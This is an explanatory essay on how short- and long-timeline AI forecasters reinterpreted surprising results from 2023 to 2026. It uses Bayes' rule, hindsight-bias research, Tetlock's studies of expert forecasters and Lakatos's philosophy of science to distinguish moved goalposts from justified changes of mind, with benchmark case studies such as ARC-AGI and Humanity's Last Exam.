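# How Both Sides of the AI Timelines Debate Reinterpreted Surprising Results

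## The two sides of the timelines debate and the predictions at issue

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions of AGI differ, sometimes by enough to move a forecast several years. A short-timeline forecaster is someone who, at the date under discussion, thought AGI or a similar milestone would more likely than not arrive within about five years. A long-timeline forecaster thought it was decades away or that current methods could not reach it.

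Forecasts that advanced AI would arrive within a few years were rare until recently. Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, recalled that expecting anything like human-level AI before 2050 used to be a bold claim. In 2016 one writer wrote 8,500 words defending the claim that advanced AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

Between 2023 and 2025, events surprised people on both sides of the debate, who often explained the surprise in a way that preserved their view. Their arguments from those years are not a guide to what AI can do today. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) recounts that in November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same month METR, an organisation that evaluates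 AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

### Dates, tests and rules

A forecast of a date is a spread of probabilities over many dates, and people summarize it in different ways. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in each of 2029 and 2030, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over the following decades. The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived, falls in 2030. The forecaster can therefore give either year without contradiction. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027*, their scenario of runaway AI progress, saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

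Much of the evidence in the debate comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. ARC-AGI-1, for example, consists of puzzles that are easy for most people but were long very hard for AI systems. OpenAI passed it in late 2024 by spending about $4,500 on computing per question, and a year later matched that performance for $11 per question, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose podcast covers AI closely. A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between systems. If the three best models score 97, 98 and 98 out of 100, and the answer key contains two mistakes, the test can no longer show which model is best.

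Long before benchmarks, people in the field had noticed that a task was often no longer called intelligent once a machine could do it. This is called the "AI effect", and chess is the usual example. Muehlhauser (2016), in a history of early AI forecasts, quotes Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Some researchers of that generation thought that getting to the essence of great chess would mean reaching the core of human intellect. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, and few people concluded that a machine now had a general mind. But at least some of the downgrading of chess came before the machine won, which makes the doubters look a little better than the label suggests. In 1983, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck were already looking back on the old faith in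 chess as a youthful one, and mentioned the brilliant players who are otherwise unexceptional.

A prediction's resolution criteria are written rules that specify what must happen, by what date, and who decides whether it did. For example, "An AI system will reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, according to the competition's own graders" specifies all three. Most public statements about AGI are closer to "AI will soon be good at mathematics", which specifies none of them. Outsiders sometimes try to add the missing criteria. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* spelled out what would fulfil Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" and estimated the chance of that at around 6%.

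### Who expected what

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, is the best-documented short-timeline forecaster. His timelines were longer in 2018, when he gave a 30% chance of machines matching human intelligence by 2040, which implies a median around 2070. By November 2020 he put even odds on passing a "point of no return" by 2030, and at the end of 2022, shortly after joining OpenAI, he lowered his median to 2027. These figures come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which his own group, the AI Futures Project, compiled from old posts and public statements.

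Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, moved in the same direction some years later. His median in 2021 was 2060, partly because he assumed that people drawn to AI safety are selected for short timelines. In July 2022 he moved it to 2050, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH (a set of competition problems) and MMLU (a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects). By April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out, his median for AGI was 2031. That was six years away, so on a strict reading Lifland was just outside the short-timeline camp when he became one of its public representatives. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he explained that the scenario's dates followed Kokotajlo's median from when the writing began.

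Elon Musk made a bolder and much vaguer prediction in April 2024, when he guessed that AI "smarter than any one human" would exist around the end of 2025. He didn't specify what it would be smarter at or who would decide. The prediction is still remembered largely because a critic keeps quoting it.

The critic is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University. He has argued for years that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, lack reliable reasoning and common sense, and that making them bigger will not supply either. He has never held that AGI is impossible. In an early 2023 conversation with the software engineer Grady Booch, who expected AGI to take several generations, Marcus called it quite possible before the end of the century. He reasoned that if the field needs seven more discoveries and makes one a decade, it will get there in about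 70 years. In February 2025, he wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) that investors had staked roughly half a trillion dollars on the idea that more data and more chips would be enough, and that the idea had failed. His dated predictions are more cautious. In *Review of past predictions*, at the start of 2025, he ruled out AGI for that year, and in December he ruled it out for 2026 and 2027 as well, which is still consistent with AGI arriving in 2029.

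In 2024, François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, said that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI "by five to 10 years" by drawing the whole industry into language models (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He was criticizing the method and gave no date for AGI's arrival. How a new benchmark result bears on his claim depends on whether the system that got the score was still a language model in the sense he meant.

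The generalist superforecasters are unusual in this camp. They were selected for their strong record on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions, and they had no theory of language models to defend. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would score a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did in July 2025. Williams compares their forecast with a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026, which has held up surprisingly well.

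Many people fit neither description. Williams accepts that AI is improving fast and heading roughly where the short-timeline camp says, but doubts the speed and scale. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the research group Epoch AI and now works at Google DeepMind, is even harder to place. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* used him as its example of a long timeline, with a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. In November 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gave his median for full automation as 2040, but Erdil also put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

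People with long timelines also don't always expect low scores. Epoch AI pointed out in a review of forecasts for 2025 that someone can predict rapid gains on benchmarks and still think AGI is distant, because they consider benchmarks a poor proxy for it. Rising scores would not contradict that person's view.

Others changed sides. One had offered bets against short timelines, and readers came to see him as "a long AI timelines guy". His short post *Updating my AI timelines* explains why he had moved substantially toward shorter timelines. The long-timelines camp as a whole has also shortened its estimates. According to 80,000 Hours, Marcus and Yann LeCun, another prominent critic of language models, once thought an AI that could replace a human worker was decades away and now put it at about ten years.

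### How opinion moved, 2023 to 2026

With the AI Futures Project's record, we can follow two people's forecasts through the whole period. The dates below are their median forecasts for the arrival of AGI, which the group now defines strictly, as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
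| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 in December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The entries in the columns are not all forecasts of the same milestone. Lifland's entry for 2021 was originally a forecast of "transformative AI", a related milestone.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Lifland's median fell by twelve years between mid-2022 and the start of 2024. He says GPT-4 was probably one reason, though he does not remember exactly why he changed his estimate. Kokotajlo's median did not change, because he had already shortened it a few months earlier. Marcus later treated GPT-4 as the point where progress had plateaued. He wrote at the start of 2025 that AI systems were still at GPT-4's level, with the possible exception of one that OpenAI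 had announced but not yet released.

That system was o3. Like its predecessor o1, it was one of a new class of "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Short timelines spread through the AI world in the winter of 2024–25. In January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company was confident it knew how to build AGI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought a "country of geniuses" in a data centre quite likely within two or three. Kokotajlo, however, lengthened his median by a year in February 2025, near the height of the excitement, persuaded mainly by an argument about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing the real work.

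By the second half of 2025, expectations for AI had fallen. The 80,000 Hours account, recorded in January 2026, gives several reasons. Many people had hoped that training on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, would improve performance on messier jobs such as booking a flight, but mostly it did not. Much of the gain from reasoning models had come from letting them think for longer, which is expensive and hard to repeat. AI also kept getting more impressive in demonstrations without changing most workplaces as much. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted arrival of AGI moved over the year from July 2031 to November 2033. In December, Marcus found it "astonishing" how far the mood had shifted in a few months, and told an audience that language models were a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, as Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025)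 reported. Yet an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks showed AI progressing about twice as fast since April 2024 as it had before.

The pessimism lasted a few months. In early February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released strong new coding models on the same day, and 80,000 Hours added a note to its explanation of the slump, saying that timelines were suddenly very short again and that both swings had probably overshot. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo and Lifland brought their AGI medians forward by about a year and a half. Their main evidence was METR's time horizon, the length of software task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They shortened their estimate of its doubling time from five and a half months to between four and four and a half.

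METR's November report on Anthropic changed their forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by that date had been under 4% in even their most aggressive model. Provided nobody deliberately slows development, they all now expect AI to become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both moved their dates later during 2025, but the surprises of 2026 moved them earlier.

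Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change and put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He added that many people were only now making updates they should have made months before. Marcus (2026) did not make such an update in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published three days after the new forecast. His argument was mostly financial: training costs keep rising, competition keeps prices down, and profits remain elusive. He acknowledged that there was a case for reliability improving, but said it might not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested.

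## How to tell a moved goalpost from a justified change of mind

Someone moves a goalpost when, after seeing a result, they change what counts as success or failure in a way that favours the view they already held. A justified change of mind can look the same, because a person who discovers a flaw in a test also changes what counts after seeing the result, and often keeps their view. To tell the two apart, it helps to work out how much the result should have changed that person's view.

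### How far a result should move a forecaster

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds. (A probability of 50% is the same as odds of 1 to 1, and 75% is the same as 3 to 1.) The rule is:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under its rival.

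Suppose someone thinks short and long timelines are equally likely. They give AI systems a 0.8 probability of beating a certain benchmark by the end of the year if short timelines are right, and 0.3 if long timelines are right. If AI systems beat the benchmark, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7. The odds go from even to 2.7 to 1, so the probability of short timelines rises from 50% to 73%. If AI systems don't beat it, the ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29, and the probability drops to 22%.

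Before the deadline, the same person should give the benchmark a 55% chance of falling, halfway between 0.8 and 0.3. Their confidence will move to 73% if it falls and 22% if it doesn't, and the average of these, weighted by their chances, is the 50% they started with: 0.55 × 73% + 0.45 × 22% = 50%. This holds whatever the numbers are. Someone who expects a test to raise their confidence on average should already be more confident before the test. So if one result would count in favor of a person's view, the other result has to count against it.

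People who start with different estimates will still have different estimates after seeing the same result. A long-timeline forecaster who gave short timelines a 10% chance should move to about 23% when AI passes the benchmark. That forecaster can reasonably still expect long timelines, but would be wrong to stay at 10%.

Suppose the benchmark falls and the long-timeline forecaster says, "My view never ruled this out. Anyone could see that benchmark was about to go." In effect, the forecaster has replaced the 0.3 with 0.8, which makes the likelihood ratio 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

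Some people could have justified 0.8 from the start as the probability that the benchmark would fall if timelines were long, because they expected rapid gains on benchmarks and thought AGI was distant anyway. But they have to accept that the benchmark standing would have been no evidence for long timelines either. A forecaster who switches from 0.3 to 0.8 only after the benchmark falls would have kept the 0.3 if it had stood, counted the result as a success and lowered their probability of short timelines from 50% to 22%. With the switch, that probability stays at 50% if the benchmark falls, so the average of the two outcomes, weighted by the original chance of each, is about 38%. This forecaster can therefore expect, before any evidence arrives, to grow more confident in long timelines.

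This error compounds over several tests. Suppose AI systems beat eight of ten such benchmarks, as short timelines would predict, and the results are independent. Someone who started at 50% and kept to both original probabilities would now be more than 99% sure of short timelines. Someone who explained away all eight and counted only the two unbeaten benchmarks as evidence would be at about 8%. Short-timeline forecasters can make the same mistake in reverse, by deciding after each failure that the benchmark was always going to be hard.

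### Why people misremember their own forecasts

A forecast that someone reports only after the outcome is known is not necessarily dishonest. In early 1972, President Nixon was about to visit China and, a few months later, the Soviet Union. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students at two Israeli universities to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. Some time after the trips, the researchers unexpectedly asked the same students to write down the probabilities they had given, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. Finally, the students marked which events they believed had happened.

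About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% when the questionnaires were about two weeks apart and 84% when they were three to six months apart. The bias was much weaker for events they believed had not happened. For those, 57% of students tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

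The sizes of the errors matter more for the timelines debate. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical answers. On that line, a student who had given an event a 30% chance, and later believed it had happened, remembered giving it about 65%. The fit was loose, and students guessing about Nixon differ from AI researchers defending a published view. But if a long-timeline forecaster's memory worked the same way, the 0.3 in the benchmark example would become 0.65, and the likelihood ratio would shrink from 2.7 to 1.2. The forecaster would then move from 50% to 55% instead of 73%, losing most of the lesson without lying about the original forecast.

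Psychologists call this hindsight bias. By the time of the review *Hindsight Bias* (2012), it had featured in more than 800 papers, and researchers had found it in young and old, in many countries, and in settings from labour disputes to medical diagnosis. It can also distort how people judge each other's work. According to the CIA (1999), intelligence analysts overrate their own past work, while others underrate it. Each side of the timelines debate may make both errors, because it judges its own forecasts as well as the other side's.

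Making an explicit prediction doesn't seem to protect people from this bias. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no forecasts before the trips what they would have predicted, and their answers showed much the same bias as those of students who had written numbers down. A written forecast helps only if someone goes back and reads it. This is one reason for pre-registration, the practice of publishing a prediction and its planned interpretation before the result can be known.

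Sometimes, though, it is right to see an event as more likely after it has happened. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, replacing each ball after you note its colour. After two reds and two blues, you would give blue a 50% chance on the next draw. If the fifth ball is blue, you should conclude that the urn probably holds more blue than you thought, and that blue had been a better bet than 50%. You would be wrong only to claim that you had thought so before the draw. In the same way, a long-timeline forecaster can fairly say, "That benchmark was easier than I believed," because this admits an error, unlike "I always thought it was easy."

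### What experts did when their forecasts failed

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided the problem of memory by recording experts' numerical forecasts before the outcomes were known. He collected forecasts on politics and economics for almost twenty years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes the project as the first large-scale exercise in geopolitical forecasting. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years' experience in their field. For each question they divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

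The book is best known for showing that these experts barely beat a strategy of giving every outcome an equal chance. But Tetlock also studied how they responded when they were wrong. To work out how far an expert should move, he needed the same three estimates as in the benchmark example: how likely the outcome was if the expert's view of the world was right, how likely it was if that view was wrong, and how confident the expert was in the view. If these are recorded before the event, Bayes' rule determines how much the expert should update after it. The book treats this as a "reputational bet", which the expert later honours or doesn't.

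Few of the experts considered how likely an outcome would be if they were wrong about the world. Collins reports that their odds almost always assumed their own interpretation was correct. So in an ordinary public argument, where nobody asks for this half of the likelihood ratio, people usually don't estimate it until after the result, when they can easily make up a number.

Tetlock placed the experts on a scale between what Isaiah Berlin called "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere, and "foxes", who draw on many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, when their forecasts failed, foxes updated their beliefs by 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by 19%. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong. When their forecasts succeeded, the figures were 60% for foxes and 80%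 for hedgehogs.

The table applies these percentages to the benchmark example. It shows where a forecaster who leans toward long timelines would end up, starting from a 50% probability of short timelines. This is only an illustration, since Tetlock's questions were about politics and the calculation treats his percentages as shares of the distance the forecast should move.

| How the forecaster updates | If the benchmark falls | If it stands | Average, weighted by probability |
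|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly by Bayes' rule | 73% | 22% | 50% |
| Like one of Tetlock's foxes | 63% | 33% | 50% |
| Like one of Tetlock's hedgehogs | 54% | 28% | 42% |
| Explaining away every unwelcome result | 50% | 22% | 38% |

The foxes are slow to change their minds, but about equally slow in both directions, so their average hardly moves. The hedgehogs concede a little when the benchmark falls, but on average they drift toward their own view. A forecaster who updates by less than the full amount may therefore just be cautious. The sign of a moved goalpost is that someone treats good news differently from bad news.

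LeCompte lists seven reasons experts had for standing firm after losing their bets: the test of the forecast was faulty; an unlikely outside shock had upset things; the predicted event nearly happened; it will still happen, only later; the world is too unpredictable for anyone to have got it right; theirs was the right mistake to make, because being wrong the other way would have been worse; or they had bad luck. Versions of most of these have appeared in the AI timelines debate, from complaints about leaked benchmark questions to AGI dates that slipped by a few years.

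Any of these reasons can be true. An expert who had expected Canada to break up could correctly point out that Quebec's separatists lost the 1995 referendum by only about one percentage point. But Collins notes that experts commonly excused their own failed predictions as near misses, while almost nobody said a rival's should be excused for the same reason. They also remembered their own past forecasts as more accurate than they had been, and other people's as less accurate.

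Tetlock tested whether accepting the hedgehogs' excuses would bring their scores up to the foxes'. Partial credit for near misses narrowed the gap, but only an implausible amount of credit closed it. Adjusting for "the right mistake" did not close it either. Some hedgehogs protested that the questions were too short-range and that they would be proved right in the long run. Collins points out that their ideologies differed so much that only a few of them could be. By the end, people who had trusted their own forecasts sounded like sceptics about forecasting in general.

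This may not all apply to AI. Tetlock's experts were filling in a survey, probably often off the top of their heads, and nobody was going to shame them in public. A well-known AI forecaster has probably thought harder about the question but also has a bigger reputation to protect, and it isn't obvious which matters more.

### Repairs that lead to new predictions

Physicists have also explained away failed predictions, sometimes brilliantly. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus was straying from the orbit astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. They kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and in 1846 they found Neptune.

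The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos tried to distinguish a repair like this from a bad excuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he thought a scientific programme has a "hard core" of central claims, which its supporters are reluctant to give up, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions. An auxiliary assumption is an extra premise that links a theory to a prediction and can be rejected instead of the theory when the prediction fails. For example, astronomers can't predict where Uranus will be tonight from Newton's laws alone. They also need assumptions about which bodies are out there and how heavy they are. If the prediction fails, at least one of the laws or assumptions is false, but logic doesn't determine whether the error is in the core or the belt.

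Lakatos allowed scientists to protect the core of a theory only if the new version predicted something that the old one did not, and that neither its rivals nor common sense would lead people to expect. Some of those new predictions also had to come true. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, he wrote that a theory is acceptable "only if it leads to the discovery of novel facts". The encyclopedia entry *Lakatos, Imre* contrasts Neptune with a repair by Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century creationist. Gosse believed that God made the world in 4004 BC, and explained fossils by saying that God created them along with everything else. This explanation fits any fossil anyone could dig up, so it gives no reason to expect one find over another.

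A repair to a theory can be fair and still turn out to be wrong. Urbain Le Verrier, who had calculated where to look for Neptune, knew that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory. He proposed that another unseen planet, Vulcan, lay close to the Sun. Astronomers looked for it and it wasn't there. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit. Le Verrier had not moved a goalpost, because he had made a new claim that observers could check.

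The same distinction applies to AI. Suppose a long-timeline forecaster believes that language models cannot reason, and predicts that they will fail a new mathematics benchmark. The forecaster's auxiliary assumption is that nothing can pass the benchmark without reasoning. A model passes, and the forecaster says that the questions must have leaked into its training data. If so, the model should do much worse on fresh questions of the same difficulty. A forecaster who predicts this and waits for the result is doing what the astronomers did, while one who claims a new leak every time the model does well on fresh questions is closer to Gosse. A short-timeline forecaster who blames a disappointing year on a shortage of chips should expect progress to pick up when the chips arrive.

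Lakatos's standard sets no deadline, and that weakness matters a good deal here. He thought that every theory has unsolved problems, that scientists may reasonably keep a theory's core before they have a testable repair, and that even a failing programme can recover. That may be sensible advice for a physicist, but in a debate about whether something will happen soon, "give it time" is one of the positions in dispute, so a repair to a timeline forecast needs its own date.

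### When the test really was at fault

Sometimes a change of criteria is justified because the test measured less than everyone thought. This is especially likely in AI, because people design tests around abilities that go together in humans. Someone who passes a bar exam can usually also read a contract, notice when a client is leaving something out and remember what was said last week. Until a machine passes the exam, nobody has had a chance to see a passing score without those other abilities. Chess is the clearest example. Deep Blue could play chess and do nothing else, so it would have been perverse to keep treating chess as a test of general intelligence just because people had once agreed that it was.

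A surprising result can also be a reason to distrust the test. Slate Star Codex, in *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"*, gives the example of sonar scans of Loch Ness, where it is reasonable to believe a scan that finds no monster but suspect the equipment if a scan finds one. Tetlock's hedgehogs similarly argued that challenges to established knowledge deserve extra scrutiny.

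This defence is sound, but people tend to use it to support more than it can. Suppose that in the benchmark example there was a 20% chance from the start that the benchmark had a serious flaw, such as leaked answers. If it had the flaw, AI systems would beat it with probability 0.9 whether timelines are short or long. If it didn't, the probability would be 0.775 under short timelines and 0.15 under long ones. These numbers combine to give the original 0.8 and 0.3.

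When the benchmark is beaten, everyone should suspect more strongly that it was flawed, especially people with long timelines. For someone evenly split between short and long timelines, the probability of a flaw rises from 20% to 33%. For a forecaster who gave short timelines only a 10% chance, it rises to 51%, so that forecaster can reasonably think the test was probably flawed. But they should still raise their probability of short timelines from 10% to 23%. The 0.3 probability of this result under long timelines already included the possibility of a flaw, so refusing to update for that reason would count it twice.

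Finding a flaw in the result can justify keeping the original forecast. If someone shows that the answers had leaked, the result was equally likely under both views, and the forecaster should go back to 10%. A moved goalpost also implies a likelihood ratio of 1, but here the investigation could have gone the other way. If it had shown that the benchmark was sound, the same forecaster should have gone up from 23% to 36%. Looking for a flaw is a fair response to a surprise only if the forecaster would also update on not finding one. According to LeCompte, Tetlock's hedgehogs were less responsive than the foxes to the quality of the evidence against them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they were only being careful.

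If a benchmark turns out to be a poor measure of general intelligence, its earlier results are weak evidence too. A long-timeline forecaster who dismisses the benchmark can't go on citing the low scores of previous years, and a short-timeline forecaster who calls it irrelevant once scores stall must also stop citing the earlier gains.

### Four questions to ask

The British doctor Archie Cochrane ran a trial comparing hospital cardiac units with care at home. The early figures slightly favoured home, but he showed a group of cardiologists the figures reversed, so that the hospital appeared to be ahead. They told him that it was unethical to continue and that he must stop the trial at once. When he then showed them the real figures, they made no such demand. Slate Star Codex argues that they had no settled opinion about how good the trial was or how big a difference should end it, and that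 they chose their standards to fit the answer they preferred.

Most people who reinterpret an AI result will never face a Cochrane. But their readers can put some of the same pressure on them by asking:

1. What did they say before the result, and where did they write it down? Their memory won't do, and neither will their opponents' memory of them. Without a record, the explanation may still be right, but they get no credit for having seen the result coming.
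2. Would they have said the same if the result had gone the other way, and would they accept the same explanation from a rival? Someone who now says that a benchmark was worthless should have been saying so while AI systems were failing it.
3. What else should we see if the explanation is true, and by when? Most of the explanations from 2023 to 2025 implied something about the next year or two, and by the end of 2026 it is often possible to check.
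4. How far did they move? Keeping the same overall view can be perfectly reasonable, but after a real surprise, not moving at all requires a flaw that someone has actually found.

The answers to these four questions can conflict. Someone who had no written forecast, and who would never have accepted the same excuse from an opponent, may still have correctly explained why a benchmark was beaten. The third question is the best guide to whether the explanation is true, while the other three are better guides to how much to trust the forecaster next time.

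## Discounting a test after its result is known

To make a benchmark, researchers write or collect tasks, settle the right answer to each and choose a scoring rule. They usually publish some of the tasks, so that developers know what to expect, and hide the rest. In François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, for example, the solver sees about three pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet introduced the puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), publishing 800 and keeping 200 private. The organisers now have two hidden sets, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). They use a fully private set to decide the competition and send a "semi-private" set to commercial models over the internet, so the companies could in theory keep a copy of it.

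Scores on a successful benchmark start low, climb, and then bunch together near the top. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, the best models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released in November 2026 all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. By the time a benchmark is saturated like this, its designers usually have a harder replacement ready, and people who disliked what the high scores implied have found reasons to distrust the results.

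### Four complaints about a high score

One reason to discount a good score is that the model may have seen the answers in training. Models learn from enormous quantities of text, which may include the answers to any test on a public website. Researchers call this contamination. The data company Scale checked for it by writing new questions to match GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Patel says in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* that some models had badly overfitted to the original questions, while Claude and GPT did just as well on the new ones. The suspicion was therefore justified for only some models, and nobody could have identified them from the original scores.

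Mistakes in the answer key are usually a poor explanation for a high score. If a tenth of the official answers are wrong, a model that gets every question right will score only 90%, so correcting the key should raise the best models' scores. A faulty key better explains scores that level off just below 100%. Mistakes in the key do cast doubt on a high score if the model keeps giving the same wrong answers as the key, because it has probably seen them before. Specialists can determine whether the key is wrong by reworking the questions without looking at the official solutions.

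A developer may also have trained the model narrowly for the test without seeing a hidden question. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Chollet and his colleagues describe how this could work. A company asks a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the successful reasoning, and repeats the process, potentially for millions of puzzles. The researchers believe something like this happened with their first two benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. Their evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given a puzzle as bare numbers, correctly named the colours ARC assigns to them, although neither ARC nor its colour code was in the prompt. That is good evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data, but it doesn't show how much of the score depended on them. Measuring that would require testing a version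 of the model without the special training, or giving the same model unfamiliar tasks that call for the same ability.

The remaining complaint is that the test has little to do with useful work, or with whatever else people took it to measure. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity. Researchers can answer it by checking whether systems that do better on the test also do better at the work. Chollet put such evidence first in his 2019 list of what an ideal benchmark should offer, and admitted that ARC did not yet offer it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the same worry, that the ARC series as a whole may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. This complaint is the hardest to check because it requires a separate measure of the work, and such measures are scarce.

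### Repairing an exam and demoting it

When a test is flawed, people can measure the same thing with better items and accept whatever score results, or they can leave the items alone and decide that the score never meant very much.

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions from many academic subjects. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools. By then the exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, had released a refined 1,000-question version called HLE-Diamond. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on this version.

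Those two recent scores belong to different models, so the gap between them is weak evidence of the refinement's effect. But 68% is far above 8%. If bad questions had produced most of the rise, a cleaner exam should have lowered the scores much more. A forecaster who distrusted the original exam could have said in advance what score on HLE-Diamond would settle the question. Running the models of early 2025 on the refined questions would also show how much of the improvement is due to the models.

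### What Chollet said about ARC before it fell

Chollet designed ARC to measure how efficiently a system learns to do tasks it was not prepared for. He regards this efficiency, rather than skill at a familiar task, as intelligence. In 2019, he suggested that a system with human-level performance on ARC could learn a wide range of tasks from a handful of demonstrations each. He called this claim "highly speculative" and compared it with Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress at chess would lead to broad mental abilities. He wrote that the claim would fail, especially if the puzzles turned out to be solvable by unintelligent shortcuts.

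By June 2024, the test had gone unbeaten for almost five years. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 5%. Chollet and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, launched a competition with more than a million dollars in prizes, including half a million for the first team to reach 85%. Knoop expected that to take years. When Patel asked whether the biggest language model might reach 80% within a year, Chollet was "pretty skeptical".

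Chollet also told Patel that he would accept a model reaching 80% by writing and running code, but that training it on millions of imitation puzzles would be cheating, because it could then succeed by memory. He thought language models lacked any ability to adapt while working on a problem. Patel replied that many believers in bigger models agreed but thought that ability would be fairly easy to add. Chollet disagreed and called it the important part.

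Chollet was less clear about what a score of 80% would mean. In a clip titled *If an LLM solves this then we'll probably have AGI*, Patel (2024) asks him whether such a score within a year would mean AGI. Chollet answers "Quite possibly yes" and adds that he would want the training data not to anticipate the test. In the full interview, he said that a fair solution would not necessarily be AGI but would probably be a huge milestone on the way. People could later cite the clip to accuse him of moving the goalposts, or the interview to defend him.

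### OpenAI's o3

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles, at about $26 per puzzle. With roughly 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%, at about $4,560 per puzzle. Both cost figures are later estimates based on OpenAI's prices for a similar model. The organisers had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

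Chollet did not dispute the result. "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3", he wrote. In his view, earlier language models memorized a huge number of small programs and fetched whichever one fitted the prompt. He thought o3 instead searched through many possible chains of reasoning, probably with another model judging them, until it had put together a new program for the puzzle. He admitted this was speculation, since OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked, but it fits what he had said in June about the missing ability. Whether o3 was still the kind of language model he had been sceptical about is a question about what caused the result, and it doesn't affect whether the test was sound.

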